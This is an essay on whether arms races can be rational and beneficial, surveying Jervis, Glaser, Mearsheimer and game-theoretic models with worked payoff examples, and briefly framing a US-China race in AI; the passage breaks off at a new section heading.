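# Whether an arms race can be a rational and beneficial policy

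## What it means for an arms race to be rational

An arms race is a competition in which rival states quickly build up military power in response to each other. The best-known cases are the race between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War and the nuclear buildup of the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Critics have long seen such races as wasteful at best and a cause of war at worst. Some scholars of international politics answer that a state may have no better option than to arm. The most prominent of them, the political scientist Charles Glaser, asks in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004) whether a given buildup was the state's best way to protect itself. The same question now arises for the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI).

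Military spending can rise without an arms race, because armies replace old equipment and adopt new technology even when no rival is pressing them. In 1958 the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016) also cites Barry Buzan and Eric Herring, who call routine upgrading "maintenance" and reserve "arms race" for states that are arming as fast as they can, or nearly so. Mahnken and colleagues admit that it is hard to say where maintenance becomes an arms race. They also warn about the metaphor. An arms race has no finish line, unlike a footrace, and the phrase suggests headlong, irrational behavior, which prejudges whether arming could be prudent.

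### The security dilemma

Governments that want only peace can still end up in an arms race. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic explanation in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argues that because no authority above states can enforce their agreements, even a security seeker, a state that wants only to keep what it has, must protect itself, and many ways of doing so make other states less safe. This is the security dilemma. A householder can bar the windows without endangering the neighbours, but a British navy strong enough to keep the shipping lanes open could also raid German coasts and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended. The British pointed out that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin.

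Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is the offence–defence balance, or how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for a given outlay. He measures it by whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. Suppose that fifty cents is enough, and that the rival adds $100 million. The state can restore its safety with $50 million. If that alarms the rival, it can offset the increase with $25 million, and the additions shrink until they stop, at about $200 million for the two together. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, the responses grow to $150 million, then $225 million, and never settle. The balance also affects crises, because a state that believes attackers have the advantage has a reason to strike first. European leaders believed this in 1914, but trenches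 and machine guns gave defenders the advantage.

Jervis's other variable is differentiation, meaning whether arms for defence can be told apart from arms for attack. Fortresses cannot be used to invade another country. Russia's broad railway gauge hampered the supply of any army that crossed the border, whether it was entering Russia or leaving. Heavy mobile guns are most useful to an attacker. Many weapons serve both purposes. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but they covered its attack on Israel in 1973. Where the two kinds of arms can be told apart, states that seek security can arm without frightening each other, and a greedy state, one that wants to expand even when it is secure, reveals its aims by what it buys. Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds.

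| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms for attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: security seekers behave like aggressors, and races are likely | A security dilemma, but rivals can often both be safe |
| **Arms for attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; attack weapons give warning | Doubly stable |

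In Jervis's judgement, Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, while most of history belongs in the box to its right. He treats nuclear weapons as equivalent to an advantage for defence, even though nobody can shield a city from them. His reason is that both sides can have a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can retaliate after absorbing an attack, and each can protect its own for much less than the other would spend trying to destroy it. A shield against missiles therefore becomes threatening, since it would let its owner attack without fearing retaliation. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defence, said in September 1967 that a heavy American anti-missile system would push the Soviets to enlarge their offensive forces until they had cancelled it out, according to the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*.

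### Deterrence and spirals

Two old views of arming lead to opposite policies. According to the deterrence model, an aggressive rival attacks when it expects to win easily, so arming keeps the peace. People who hold this view tend to cite the 1930s. According to the spiral model, arming frightens a rival that wanted only safety. The rival arms in response, the first state takes this as proof of hostility, and fear grows on both sides until one of them attacks out of fear. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later blamed the First World War on this process.

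Jervis describes how a failure of empathy can drive a spiral. Leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful assume that the rival knows it too, so they take any objection as evidence of guilt. When senators examined the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson quoted a biblical proverb in response to the idea that another country might feel threatened: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Soviet leaders similarly took reports from the spy Klaus Fuchs as proof of an intensive American effort to build a hydrogen bomb, and they set up a second team of theorists to speed up their own effort, as Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* recounts.

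An arms race can spiral without either state being irrational. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) models an arms race between states unsure of each other's aims and finds that a buildup can rationally raise a rival's fears even when neither side is biased. A greedy state would also build, so the rival is right to treat the buildup as some evidence of greed.

The two models differ largely in the kind of rival they assume a state faces, and the state often does not know which kind it has. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis thinks their policy would have suited a Germany content with its borders, but that it helped to destroy Europe.

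### Three games

Officials sometimes rank the possible outcomes much as a game theorist would. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that if only one of Britain and Russia built a railway, that country would gain. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be gone, but Britain would be no worse off militarily. The author recommended building. Jervis, who quotes the memorandum, points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

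The tables below include that possibility. Each state either holds back or races. The numbers run from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's result first.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. Rational players can't avoid this outcome in a single round. If the game repeats indefinitely, each side can make its restraint depend on the other's, and cooperation becomes possible.

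**Stag hunt**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's hunters, who can trap a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. Both states like mutual restraint best, and A should race only if it expects B to race. If the payoffs measure how much A values each outcome, and not just the order of its preferences, A should hold back when it puts the chance of B's restraint above one half. If the payoff for being caught unarmed falls from 1 to −5, that chance must be above seven-eighths. American officials who argued over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb were in effect disputing how bad being caught unarmed would be. Opponents thought the country was strong enough to live with a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead made catastrophe "all but certain".

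**Deadlock**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In deadlock, each state races whatever the other does, and each prefers a race to mutual restraint. A greedy state that expects to win the race might have these preferences, as might a government that values its arms industry for its own sake. Better inspection or more trust will not lead to mutual restraint, because neither side wants it.

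Two rivals may rank the outcomes differently, so Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, use the names of these games for the preferences of a single state. If A has the preferences of the stag hunt and B those of deadlock, B will race, and A's best reply is to race as well, even though A would prefer that both hold back. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that in the usual prisoner's dilemma models, weapons do not accumulate from one round to the next and states cannot use them. If a race is the worst outcome for both sides, the game is Chicken rather than one of these three, and a state that is sure its rival will race should hold back. Downs and colleagues consider Chicken too unstable to describe a long arms race. It will matter more for AI, where a race could be disastrous for both sides.

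### Best for whom?

An arms race can be rational without being beneficial. It is rational for a state if racing is the state's best policy, given its aims and the options really open to it. Whether the race leaves both rivals better off than mutual restraint would, and whether it is good for everyone else, are separate questions. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each state's best policy, but it leaves both worse off than mutual restraint would. In deadlock, racing is again each state's best policy, and it leaves both better off, at least by their own judgment. The payoff tables don't include third parties, so they can't show whether a race is good for everyone else.

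The American nuclear buildup of the 1960s is a case where the answers differ. McNamara (1967), in the speech *Mutual Deterrence*, argued that the United States must be able to destroy the Soviet Union even after a surprise attack, and that planners had to assume a "worst plausible case". Soviet intentions were "in a sense" irrelevant, because the United States would maintain its forces whatever they were. A state reasons this way when arming is its best reply to anything its rival does. McNamara counted more than 2,200 weapons on the alert forces and estimated that 400 of them, if they got through, would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Planning for the worst case led to this large margin, and Soviet planners could reason in the same way.

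Yet in June of that year McNamara had spoken of the "insane road" that both countries were following (quoted by the National Security Archive, 2021). The two statements are compatible. If McNamara was right about deterrence, neither government could safely stop alone, but both would have been better off stopping together. People in neutral countries were even worse off, because they lived with fallout from weapons tests and the risk of a war over which they had no say. The balance of harms and benefits was different for America's allies, because the same arsenal protected them.

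A policy can be reasonable given what is known at the time and still turn out badly, just as a reckless policy can turn out well. Around 1960 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. After taking office, McNamara looked into this "missile gap" and found that it was in America's favour. In an interview, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he insisted that the Air Force had made its estimate in good faith, at a time when Americans knew very little about Soviet forces. A buildup based on that estimate could have been rational even though the danger did not exist. Whether leaders acted rationally depends on what they knew and what they could reasonably have found out. Whether arms races tend to be beneficial depends on their outcomes, and a single case is not enough to establish that.

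### Racing in AI, and the evidence

Racing in AI means speeding up AI development to get or stay ahead of a rival state, accepting more expense, less caution or worse relations in return. A government could pay for data centres and power stations, forbid the sale of advanced chips to the rival, press companies to shorten safety testing, rush new systems into weapons and intelligence work, or turn down agreements that would slow both sides. Competition between companies may produce much of the same speed, but it is not in itself a race between states. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most or all of the economically and militarily relevant thinking that people do, or superintelligence, which would greatly exceed people in almost every kind of thinking. Whoever built either first might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose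 its will on all rivals without unacceptable losses. The danger peculiar to this race is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system, which could ruin the winner as well as the loser.

No pair of states has yet run such a race to its end, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Modellers can work out what rational states would do under given assumptions, but this doesn't show that the assumptions are true. Historians can learn from the archives why governments armed, but they can't test what would have happened before 1914 if the German fleet had been smaller. Statisticians can compare many rivalries at once, but Mahnken and colleagues note that there are few races to count and the data on spending are poor. They add that scholars still dispute whether races help to cause wars or are only symptoms of the quarrels behind them. Experimenters can change one condition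 at a time, but their volunteers don't risk losing a country. Deciding whether a race ended in war also takes judgement. Huntington listed eight races that had not, and Downs and colleagues reprint his list. It includes the race between Britain and Germany, which Huntington dated from 1898 to 1912, although the two countries went to war in 1914.

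## Glaser's theory of when a state should race

Researchers who study arms races and war usually ask whether one tends to follow the other. Glaser thinks the comparison that matters is with how the state would have fared if it had not armed. A government that arms against a dangerous neighbour and then has to fight may have had no better choice. Thomas Pankratz, reviewing Glaser's 2004 article, says it starts from the complaint that earlier analysts had not separated a state's interests and surroundings from the effects of its arming. Glaser worked on his alternative for nearly two decades and presented it at book length in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010).

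### Assumptions and variables

Glaser is a realist, one of the scholars who put power at the centre of relations between leading states. He starts from two assumptions common in general theories of world politics. The first, which Jervis shared, is anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. The second is that each state is a single rational actor with a well-defined national interest. Glaser admits in his university's magazine, GW Research (2011), that the second assumption "clearly is not accurate", but he uses it to isolate the effect of external pressure. If a rational government in the same position would also arm, then a state's decision to arm can be explained without foolish leaders or ambitious admirals.

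Glaser takes from Jervis the point that anarchy is constant while the appeal of competition varies. Britain and Germany once built battleships against each other and are now allies, although there has been no world government in either period. So while many realists conclude from anarchy alone that states must always compete hard for security, Glaser adds three kinds of variables.

Glaser begins with motives, which may be security or greed. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), he emphasizes that a greedy state can also be afraid. Such a rival fits neither the deterrence model, where the rival feels safe, nor the spiral model, where it is not greedy. Weapons that would deter it may also increase its fear, and frightened states compromise less, take harder lines in crises and have more reason to attack preventively, before a rival becomes stronger. A state facing such a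 rival needs forces that can defeat an attack but are of little use for launching one.

The material variables determine what a state's forces could do in a war. Glaser defines power as the resources a state can turn into armed forces, compared with its rival's. The richer state is more likely to win an arms race. But he calls it a grave mistake to consider power alone, because the offence–defence balance can make up for a lack of power. A wide ocean makes a country hard to invade, and a nuclear force that can retaliate deters even a much wealthier enemy. A state with these advantages could lose an arms race, ending up with fewer weapons than its rival, and still be safe.

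The last variable is information, above all what a state knows about its rival's motives and what the rival knows about the state's. Glaser's example is that the United States worries far more about a possible Iranian bomb than about Britain's existing arsenal. He thinks much of the Cold War argument between American hawks and doves was about this variable. Hawks wanted more arms to deter the Soviet Union because they thought it was bent on expansion, while doves wanted policies that would calm it because they thought it was mostly frightened.

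Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, argues that the security dilemma cannot work without beliefs about motives, which some realists think do not belong in a theory about power. Two states that wanted only safety, and knew this about each other, would have no reason to compete. Confidence that the United States had no hostile intentions also explains, in his view, why Western Europe and Japan did not arm against it after the Cold War, when no other country came near it in power. This case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Glaser also reports William Wohlforth's explanation that the American lead was too large for anyone to challenge. Glaser answers that a Europe that feared American conquest would have united and found the resources to challenge it, which is plausible but hard to check.

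### How to decide

On Glaser's approach, a state whose neighbour has a growing army should start by listing all its options. It could race for a military advantage, or hold back to avoid setting off the security dilemma. It could also seek allies, or try to build international institutions that make cheating easier to detect and cooperation less risky. If it arms, it can choose between different kinds of forces, such as a line of fortresses or a tank army. Glaser remarks that a state which unilaterally switches to purely defensive forces is already doing most of what a cooperative policy would involve. An official who compares racing only with doing nothing will favour racing more often than is justified.

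The state then has to predict how the neighbour will respond to each option. The rival may arm in response and take away the gain from the state's buildup, which is a common argument against arming. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, points out that this explains why the state ends up less safe than it was just after its buildup, but not why it ends up less safe than before it started. A net loss requires something else, such as both armies becoming better suited to attack or the neighbour forming a worse opinion of the state's intentions.

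Glaser next compares what the state could do militarily after both sides have acted, such as whether it could stop an invasion or retaliate after a nuclear strike. The number of ships or missiles matters only as far as it affects these abilities. A state that can already do both gains little by getting further ahead.

The state must also consider what its neighbour would infer about its motives from each option. Glaser distinguishes attack weapons that a state needs for its own defence from those it could do without. A well-informed rival should infer little from the first kind and much more from the second. It might still misjudge the second kind, since a government may buy unnecessary weapons to trade away in negotiations or to satisfy interests at home. A state that wants only security can also have good reasons to buy attack weapons. Attack may be far easier than defence, or the state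 may have promised to protect distant allies. It may also need to retake territory lost at the start of a war, or want to deter an invader with the threat of a counterattack.

Glaser adds that a buildup can make a rival more hostile, even if no official changes their mind, by shifting power within its government towards people who already wanted to compete. Restraint may likewise strengthen the rival's moderates, but it may also persuade a greedy government that the restrained state is weak.

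The state compares the military and political results of its options, then picks the one that leaves it most secure on balance, given how likely it thinks it is to face each kind of rival. Its choice depends roughly on the following conditions.

| | Favours racing | Favours restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Power** | The state can outbuild its rival | The rival can match whatever the state builds |
| **Ease of defence** | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
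| **Kinds of arms** | Only arms that could also attack will protect the state | The state can protect itself with arms that threaten nobody |
| **Rival's motives** | Probably greedy | Probably a security seeker |
| **Effect on the rival's beliefs** | The rival will think the same of the state either way | Restraint would reassure the rival |

These conditions interact. A rich country protected by an ocean could win an arms race but hardly needs to. A poor country on an open plain may be in danger whether or not it races, and should probably look for allies.

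Glaser found the interaction between a security seeker and a greedy state awkward to model. A security seeker that faces another security seeker has the preferences of the stag hunt, in which it likes mutual restraint best. If it faces a greedy rival, conquering some of that rival's territory might make it safer, so its preferences change to those of the prisoner's dilemma. Some of his colleagues in game theory objected that a player's payoffs shouldn't depend on the opponent's type. Glaser granted that a better version would need a game with several periods, in which gains in one period affect safety in later ones.

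### A worked example

This example uses illustrative scores from 0 to 100 to show how secure a state is after its rival has responded.

| | Against a greedy rival | Against a security seeker |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 60 | 60 |
| **Hold back** | 20 | 90 |
| **Hold back, where defence is easier** | 50 | 90 |

Racing has a payoff of 60 whether or not the rival is greedy. Holding back has a payoff of 90 if the rival wants only security, but 20 if it is greedy. If the chance of a greedy rival is *p*, the average payoff of holding back is 20*p* + 90(1 − *p*), or 90 − 70*p*. Racing is therefore better when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%.

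If defence becomes easier, perhaps because the state has put its missiles where no first strike can reach them, holding back against a greedy rival yields 50. The average payoff from holding back becomes 90 − 40*p*, so racing is better only when *p* is above 75%. A state that puts the chance of greed at 60% should therefore race in the first situation and hold back in the second, even though it has learned nothing new about the rival.

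The example favors racing because it assumes that racing scores the same against both types of adversary. If a buildup frightened a security seeker, so that racing scored only 45 against it, the threshold in the first situation would rise from 43% to about 53%. Officials who are sure of their own peaceful intentions, like those Jervis described, easily overlook this effect.

It also shows what is wrong with planning for the worst case, as McNamara said the United States had to do. A planner who assumes that the rival is greedy will race in both situations, because racing yields 60, while holding back against a greedy rival yields 20 in the first situation and 50 in the second. If the true chance of greed is 10%, holding back would yield 83 on average in the first situation, so the planner loses 23 points of security by racing. Jervis had suggested that states tend to assume the worst when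 they cannot read a rival's motives from its weapons. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser calls that judgement logically flawed. A state that has learned nothing about its rival's motives should not change its estimate of them, and a state that assumes the worst may adopt policies that are too provocative.

### Rational and suboptimal races

Glaser distinguishes two kinds of arms race. When a state's situation calls for a buildup, he argues, arming is its best policy, even if the buildup might provoke a war. A buildup that doesn't suit the situation is suboptimal, meaning that it leaves the state less secure than another available policy would have. In his view, these suboptimal races are the dangerous ones because they make war more likely than it had to be.

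Glaser concludes from this that a race has no consequences of its own when it is a state's best option. Suppose that a greedy neighbour would attack with a probability of 50% if the state held back and 30% if it armed. If the state armed and war came anyway, a historian would see a race followed by a war, even though the race made war less likely. The neighbour's greed, and the ease with which it could attack, caused both the race and the war.

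The argument is a useful warning about statistics, but taken literally it implies that a rational race has no effects, which is too strong. A rational race still costs money, and it can affect when a war breaks out and how many people die in it. A state might even rationally choose a policy that makes war more likely, if the alternative is a high chance of losing one. Glaser can claim only that the race did no harm compared with the state's next-best option.

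A further difficulty is that Glaser would attribute the loss both states suffer in a prisoner's dilemma to their environment, since neither government made a mistake. The environment may be the wrong thing to focus on if the aim is to prevent the war. Jervis observed that because arms control analysts could not change the number of great powers, they concentrated on how security policies can cause wars. A treaty with good inspection might give both states an option that neither had before, and racing might then no longer be the best one. Glaser's test also covers only the state that arms, so it leaves out neutral countries.

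If a state's situation does not cause suboptimal races, something inside the state must. Glaser mainly suspects domestic interests that distort policy. Armed services want larger budgets and, in his judgement, generally favour offensive plans. They also supply much of the information that governments rely on. In the 1992 article he cites Raymond Garthoff, who reported that American supporters of MIRVs, missiles with several warheads that can hit separate targets, exaggerated Soviet progress on the same technology to strengthen their case. Other scholars he draws on blame a nationwide failure to evaluate policy, in which nobody with enough standing checks the official reasons for it.

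In the worked example, suppose that the evidence supports a 20% chance that the rival is greedy, but a navy that wants more ships persuades the cabinet that the chance is 60%. The cabinet expects 48 from holding back and 60 from racing, so it races. Based on the actual evidence, it should have expected 76 from holding back. The state has acted suboptimally, even though every minister may have reasoned correctly from the figures they were given.

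Glaser is the scholar best known for arguing that an arms race can be rational, but he thinks states often race when they should not. According to Pankratz, Glaser found that nearly all the states whose twentieth-century buildups he examined had made themselves less secure by arming, a result Pankratz calls surprising.

### Judging a race without hindsight

Calling a policy "suboptimal" is a judgement about its rationality, so it has to be based on what the government could have known at the time. A historian who knows the outcome will be tempted to condemn restraint if the rival turned out to be greedy, and to call a buildup foolish if the country later lost a war.

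A historian can in principle avoid this by using only the evidence of the time and asking whether anyone had then proposed something better, but that evidence is often too imprecise. The 1992 article cites several scholars who think that Germany's leaders evaluated their position badly before the First World War. It also cites Scott Sagan, who argued in 1986 that these failures had been exaggerated and that Germany had strong strategic reasons for what it did. Scholars were thus still disagreeing some seventy years after the event, even with the archives open. Small disagreements about what it was reasonable to believe can reverse a verdict. If the threshold is 43%, a historian who thinks a reasonable German estimate of the danger was 35% must condemn the race, while one who thinks it was 50% must approve it.

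A finding that a race was suboptimal is therefore convincing only if another policy would have been better under any beliefs a sensible government could have held. Some races may be suboptimal even by this generous standard. A state that challenges a richer rival, which can outbuild it and has every reason to, can tell that racing is unwise without a precise estimate of that rival's motives.

The offence–defence balance is no easier to establish. John Mearsheimer, a realist at the University of Chicago, doubts that it is a useful concept. Glaser himself notes a paper in which Fearon argues that the frequency of war over long historical periods contradicts what one would expect from the balance. If nobody can say with confidence whether attack or defence had the advantage at a given time, a verdict that depends on the answer is also uncertain. The balance is easier to judge for nuclear weapons,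 because whether a force could survive a first strike is a more definite question than whether attackers had the advantage in 1914.

### Divided governments and unequal powers

Real governments do not act as one mind, and Glaser does not claim that they do. He argues in the 2003 essay that his kind of theory should describe what a rational state would do, and that a complementary theory of suboptimal decisions should explain why real states act differently.

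Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, objects to this division of labour. He argues that if great powers are often reckless, as Glaser's own cases suggest, then a theory of rational conduct explains little of what they do. Glaser can only advise them, and he doesn't explain how they might come to take the advice. Mearsheimer contrasts him with Jack Snyder, another defensive realist, who does have a theory of domestic politics. Snyder argues that governments run by coalitions of interest groups that trade support for one another's projects are more prone to foolish expansion than democracies or unified oligarchies. Someone who accepts this theory can at least predict which governments might take Glaser's advice.

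The criticism does little to weaken the case that arming can be rational, because a standard of good policy can be correct even if most governments fall short of it. But a government applying the standard has to predict its rival's reply, and it may predict wrongly if it assumes the rival is rational, since domestic interests such as a navy lobby can influence the rival's policy. Glaser therefore cannot leave the theory of suboptimal conduct to others, because his own decision procedure depends on it.

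Mearsheimer also disputes the history, arguing that the states Glaser considers reckless often calculated sensibly and then had bad luck or made an error. He and Sebastian Rosato have since written a book about whether states are rational, and they defend it against critics in *Homo Theoreticus* (2024). If they are right, some of the races that Glaser calls suboptimal were reasonable gambles that failed.

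Pankratz also thinks that Glaser's analysis presupposes great powers of similar strength, which no longer existed in 2004, and that it cannot be used to decide what small or middle-sized states should do about arms races. This criticism is only partly fair, because relative power is one of Glaser's variables, and he argues that oceans and nuclear weapons can sometimes make a weaker state safe. Pankratz himself applies the theory to an unequal case when he suggests that the United States, then arming heavily with no equal opponent in sight, should ask whether its buildup was suboptimal. Still, Glaser's historical cases are all great powers. A small state beside a large one can rarely win a race, so it usually has to choose between allies, concessions and some inexpensive way of making invasion painful, and Glaser's cases offer little guidance on that choice.

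### The case for competing anyway

Mearsheimer is the leading offensive realist. According to *The Best Defense*, a review in The National Interest of his 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, realists all agree that states must rely on themselves and need power to do so, but they disagree about whether a state should stop seeking power once it has enough. Defensive realists such as Glaser think it often should, because trying to get more will provoke others. Offensive realists think a state can rarely be sure how much is enough, so it should take what power it can get without too great a sacrifice.

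The worked example can illustrate the disagreement. Holding back against a greedy rival scored 20 there, which is unpleasant but survivable. If holding back might lead to the state's destruction, a score of −200 could be more accurate. Racing would then be better whenever the chance of a greedy rival was above about 10%. Few states could put the chance that a powerful rival will turn greedy within a generation below that, because, as Glaser accepts, leaders cannot bind their successors. But the calculation assumes that racing is safe. If a race could also end in the state's destruction, the score for racing has to fall too, and higher stakes no longer automatically favour it.

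In his 2011 critique, Mearsheimer also sets aside his doubts about the offence–defence balance and signalling, and accepts Glaser's theory for the sake of argument. He supposes that one or two states are the first to follow it, while other great powers remain reckless. Glaser agrees that reckless powers are common. Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all started wars that ruined them. Such states are hard to deter because they may attack even when a sensible government would see that it was going to lose. An alliance against them may form too late, since each member would prefer the others to do the fighting, and some members may be foolish too. Even if the alliance wins, the state that followed Glaser's theory has had to fight an expensive war.

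Mearsheimer concludes that the safest course for a rational state in such a world is to be much stronger than any other. Such a state is less likely to be attacked, will win quickly if it is, and does not depend on unreliable friends. A state should therefore aim to be the preponderant power, though not to dominate the whole system, and should take risks to get there. He thinks it should seriously consider preventive war against a rising power that might grow too ambitious. On this view, following Glaser's logic in the world as it is would often mean competing hard.

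Glaser writes in GW Research that under some conditions competition, and even war, will be a security seeker's best strategy. In *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024), he repeats that the standard prescription for a greedy rival is to deter it, and says that the difficulty arises when the rival is insecure. He argues that offensive realists treat one set of conditions as permanent. States usually know something about each other's motives, and it makes no sense to ignore that knowledge and prepare for the worst. Gaining power also has a drawback when it frightens others into arming. By the realists' own logic of self-help, a state should restrain itself or join an agreement when doing so will make it safest.

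Much of Mearsheimer's argument fits within this answer. Holding back is riskier in a world full of reckless powers, and under Glaser's rule, states should already race more readily there. But recklessness differs from greed, and here Mearsheimer has found a real gap. Good defences discourage a greedy state that judges its chances accurately. They may not discourage a government that misjudges its chances, so a defensive advantage protects a state less than the worked example implies. Superior strength may not discourage such a government either. Mearsheimer concedes that a reckless state might start a losing war anyway, and that a first mover which goes on the offensive will probably make its reckless rivals feel more threatened and respond more aggressively. His case then depends on winning quickly and with few losses once deterrence has failed, which no amount of superiority makes possible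 against a rival with a secure nuclear force.

The two theories lead to different advice about China. In 2003 Glaser reported that offensive realists wanted to slow China's economic growth and prolong its military inferiority, while defensive realists wanted limits on American missile defences. He has since kept to the defensive realist position. In *Retrench, Defend, Compete* (2025), he argues that geography and nuclear weapons should keep the United States secure as China rises, and that the main danger of war comes from territorial disputes, above all over Taiwan.

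## Mathematical models of arming between states

Glaser and Mearsheimer disagree largely about how a rival would reply to a buildup. Anyone building a mathematical model has to work out that reply, because they must specify who the players are, what each can do and how much each values the possible outcomes. Lewis Richardson, a British mathematician, built one of the first such models, a pair of equations, in 1919. In his model, a state adds arms faster the more threatening its rival's forces look, and more slowly the more its own people resist the expense. Jervis's calculations about offsetting a rival's spending follow much the same pattern. But as Fearon points out, Richardson's states react automatically, so his equations can't show whether arming was a good decision. Most later models treat arming as a choice.

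### When restraint can work

Downs and colleagues model two states that repeatedly choose between arming and holding back. Each state's payoffs depend on how it ranks the four possible outcomes. A state that wants to slow the race can cut its arms unilaterally, bargain tacitly by matching the other state's restraint or arming, or negotiate an agreement.

Which of these methods might work depends on how the rival ranks the possible outcomes. A rival with stag hunt preferences arms only because it fears being the only one without weapons, so a visible unilateral cut may be enough to stop it. A rival with prisoner's dilemma preferences would exploit such a cut. It will hold back only if arming would end the other side's restraint, so the state has to make its own restraint conditional, either by treaty or by example. None of these methods will work against a rival with deadlock preferences.

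Conditional restraint also requires each side to know what the other has done. Downs and colleagues identify four obstacles to this, which are poor intelligence, deliberate deception, ambiguous actions, and governments that don't fully control their own forces. If two states match each other's moves, and each has a 5% chance per round of mistaking restraint for a buildup, they have only about a 36% chance of getting through ten rounds without a false alarm. After a false alarm, strict matching makes them take turns retaliating. Errors can even start a race between states whose preferences would prevent one if each knew what the other was doing. Quick detection helps because it shortens each round. If a state can discover a buildup and respond within a week, Downs and colleagues treat it as playing one round a week, so a cheat gains only a week's lead.

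The models also show that a purely defensive measure may not slow a race. If defences make each enemy weapon 10% less effective, the rival needs about 10% more weapons, at about 10% more cost, to do the same damage. If the higher cost leads it to settle for 10% less damage, it builds about as many weapons as before. If it settles for only 5% less, it builds more, and if it settles for 15% less, it builds fewer. Glaser's case for defensive forces can still be right, but such forces will not necessarily shrink the rival's arsenal.

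### What a buildup reveals

In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, two states are uncertain about each other's aims. Each is either greedy or a security seeker, and knows its own type. Each also gets a private intelligence report about the other, which is right more often than not. A state becomes trusting after a good report and fearful after a bad one, but it doesn't know which report the other state has received. The states choose whether to build arms and whether to attack. If neither attacks, they update their beliefs and have one more chance to attack. The model assumes that the attacker has an advantage. Without that advantage, two security seekers would never have a reason to fight each other, so there would be no danger of a tragic war.

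In one equilibrium of this game, a set of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own, every kind of state builds except the trusting security seeker. A buildup then raises fear even in a rival that reasons without bias, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is greedy, and that 40% of security seekers are fearful. Of every 100 possible rivals, 30 are greedy and build, and another 28 are fearful security seekers who also build. A state that sees its rival build should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that the rival is greedy from 30% to about 52%.

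The estimate also depends on how frightened the state thinks its rival is. If the state believes that only 10% of security seekers would be afraid of it, the same buildup should raise its estimate of the probability that the rival is greedy to 81%. Acheson's proverb about the guilty relies on the same reasoning. Kydd therefore needs two levels of uncertainty in his model, one about the rival's aims and another about what the rival believes about the state's aims.

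A state that doesn't build arms shows that it is a security seeker, because a greedy state would have built them. Economists call this kind of restraint a costly signal, an action that is believable because a state with other aims would lose too much by copying it. Kydd finds that weak states and states that would lose heavily from racing and war are especially likely to send this signal. Extra arms would presumably do little for a weak state, and a state that would suffer badly in a race has more to gain from calming its rival.

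A concession is a useful signal of a state's intentions only if it carries a moderate risk. If it has no military importance, a greedy state will make it too, so other states learn nothing from it. If it would leave the state open to conquest, even a sincere security seeker won't make it. One possible example of a moderate risk is the neutrality of Belgium, which the powers settled at a conference in London in the 1830s. In a letter that Downs and colleagues quote, the British foreign minister, Lord Palmerston, argued that France ought to take it as proof of the powers' "pacific spirit", since the northern powers had given up their natural invasion route into France. Britain lost a route of attack but kept the Channel and its navy, so the risk was tolerable.

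Messages that are free to send can also sometimes carry information. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström distinguish three kinds of player. A normal player arms only if it is almost sure that its opponent will, a fairly tough one prefers to do whatever its opponent does, and a very tough one is the most eager to arm. The normal and very tough players mainly want the opponent not to arm, so both have a reason to send a conciliatory message. The fairly tough player mainly wants to know what the opponent will do, and may send a harsher message if that brings a clearer answer. Messages can therefore help players coordinate, but a friendly message is weak evidence of good intentions because a very tough player would send it too.

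Kydd (2000), in *Arms races and arms control*, formalizes the hawks' account of what a race reveals, known as the deterrence model. Kydd remarks that game theorists had paid it less attention than the spiral model or the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the model, two states are in dispute, and neither knows how heavy a burden of arms the other can bear. Each can keep racing or give way. Racing is expensive, but once one side drops out, both know more about which is stronger and can settle on terms that reflect this. The race may therefore lower the risk of war if the states might otherwise have fought because each overestimated its own position.

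This works only if the state that falls behind accepts the worse terms rather than attacking before the gap grows. Fearon found in a separate model that heavier arms burdens lead states to make more aggressive demands and run a higher risk of war when they bargain in a crisis without knowing each other's costs of fighting.

### How many weapons are enough

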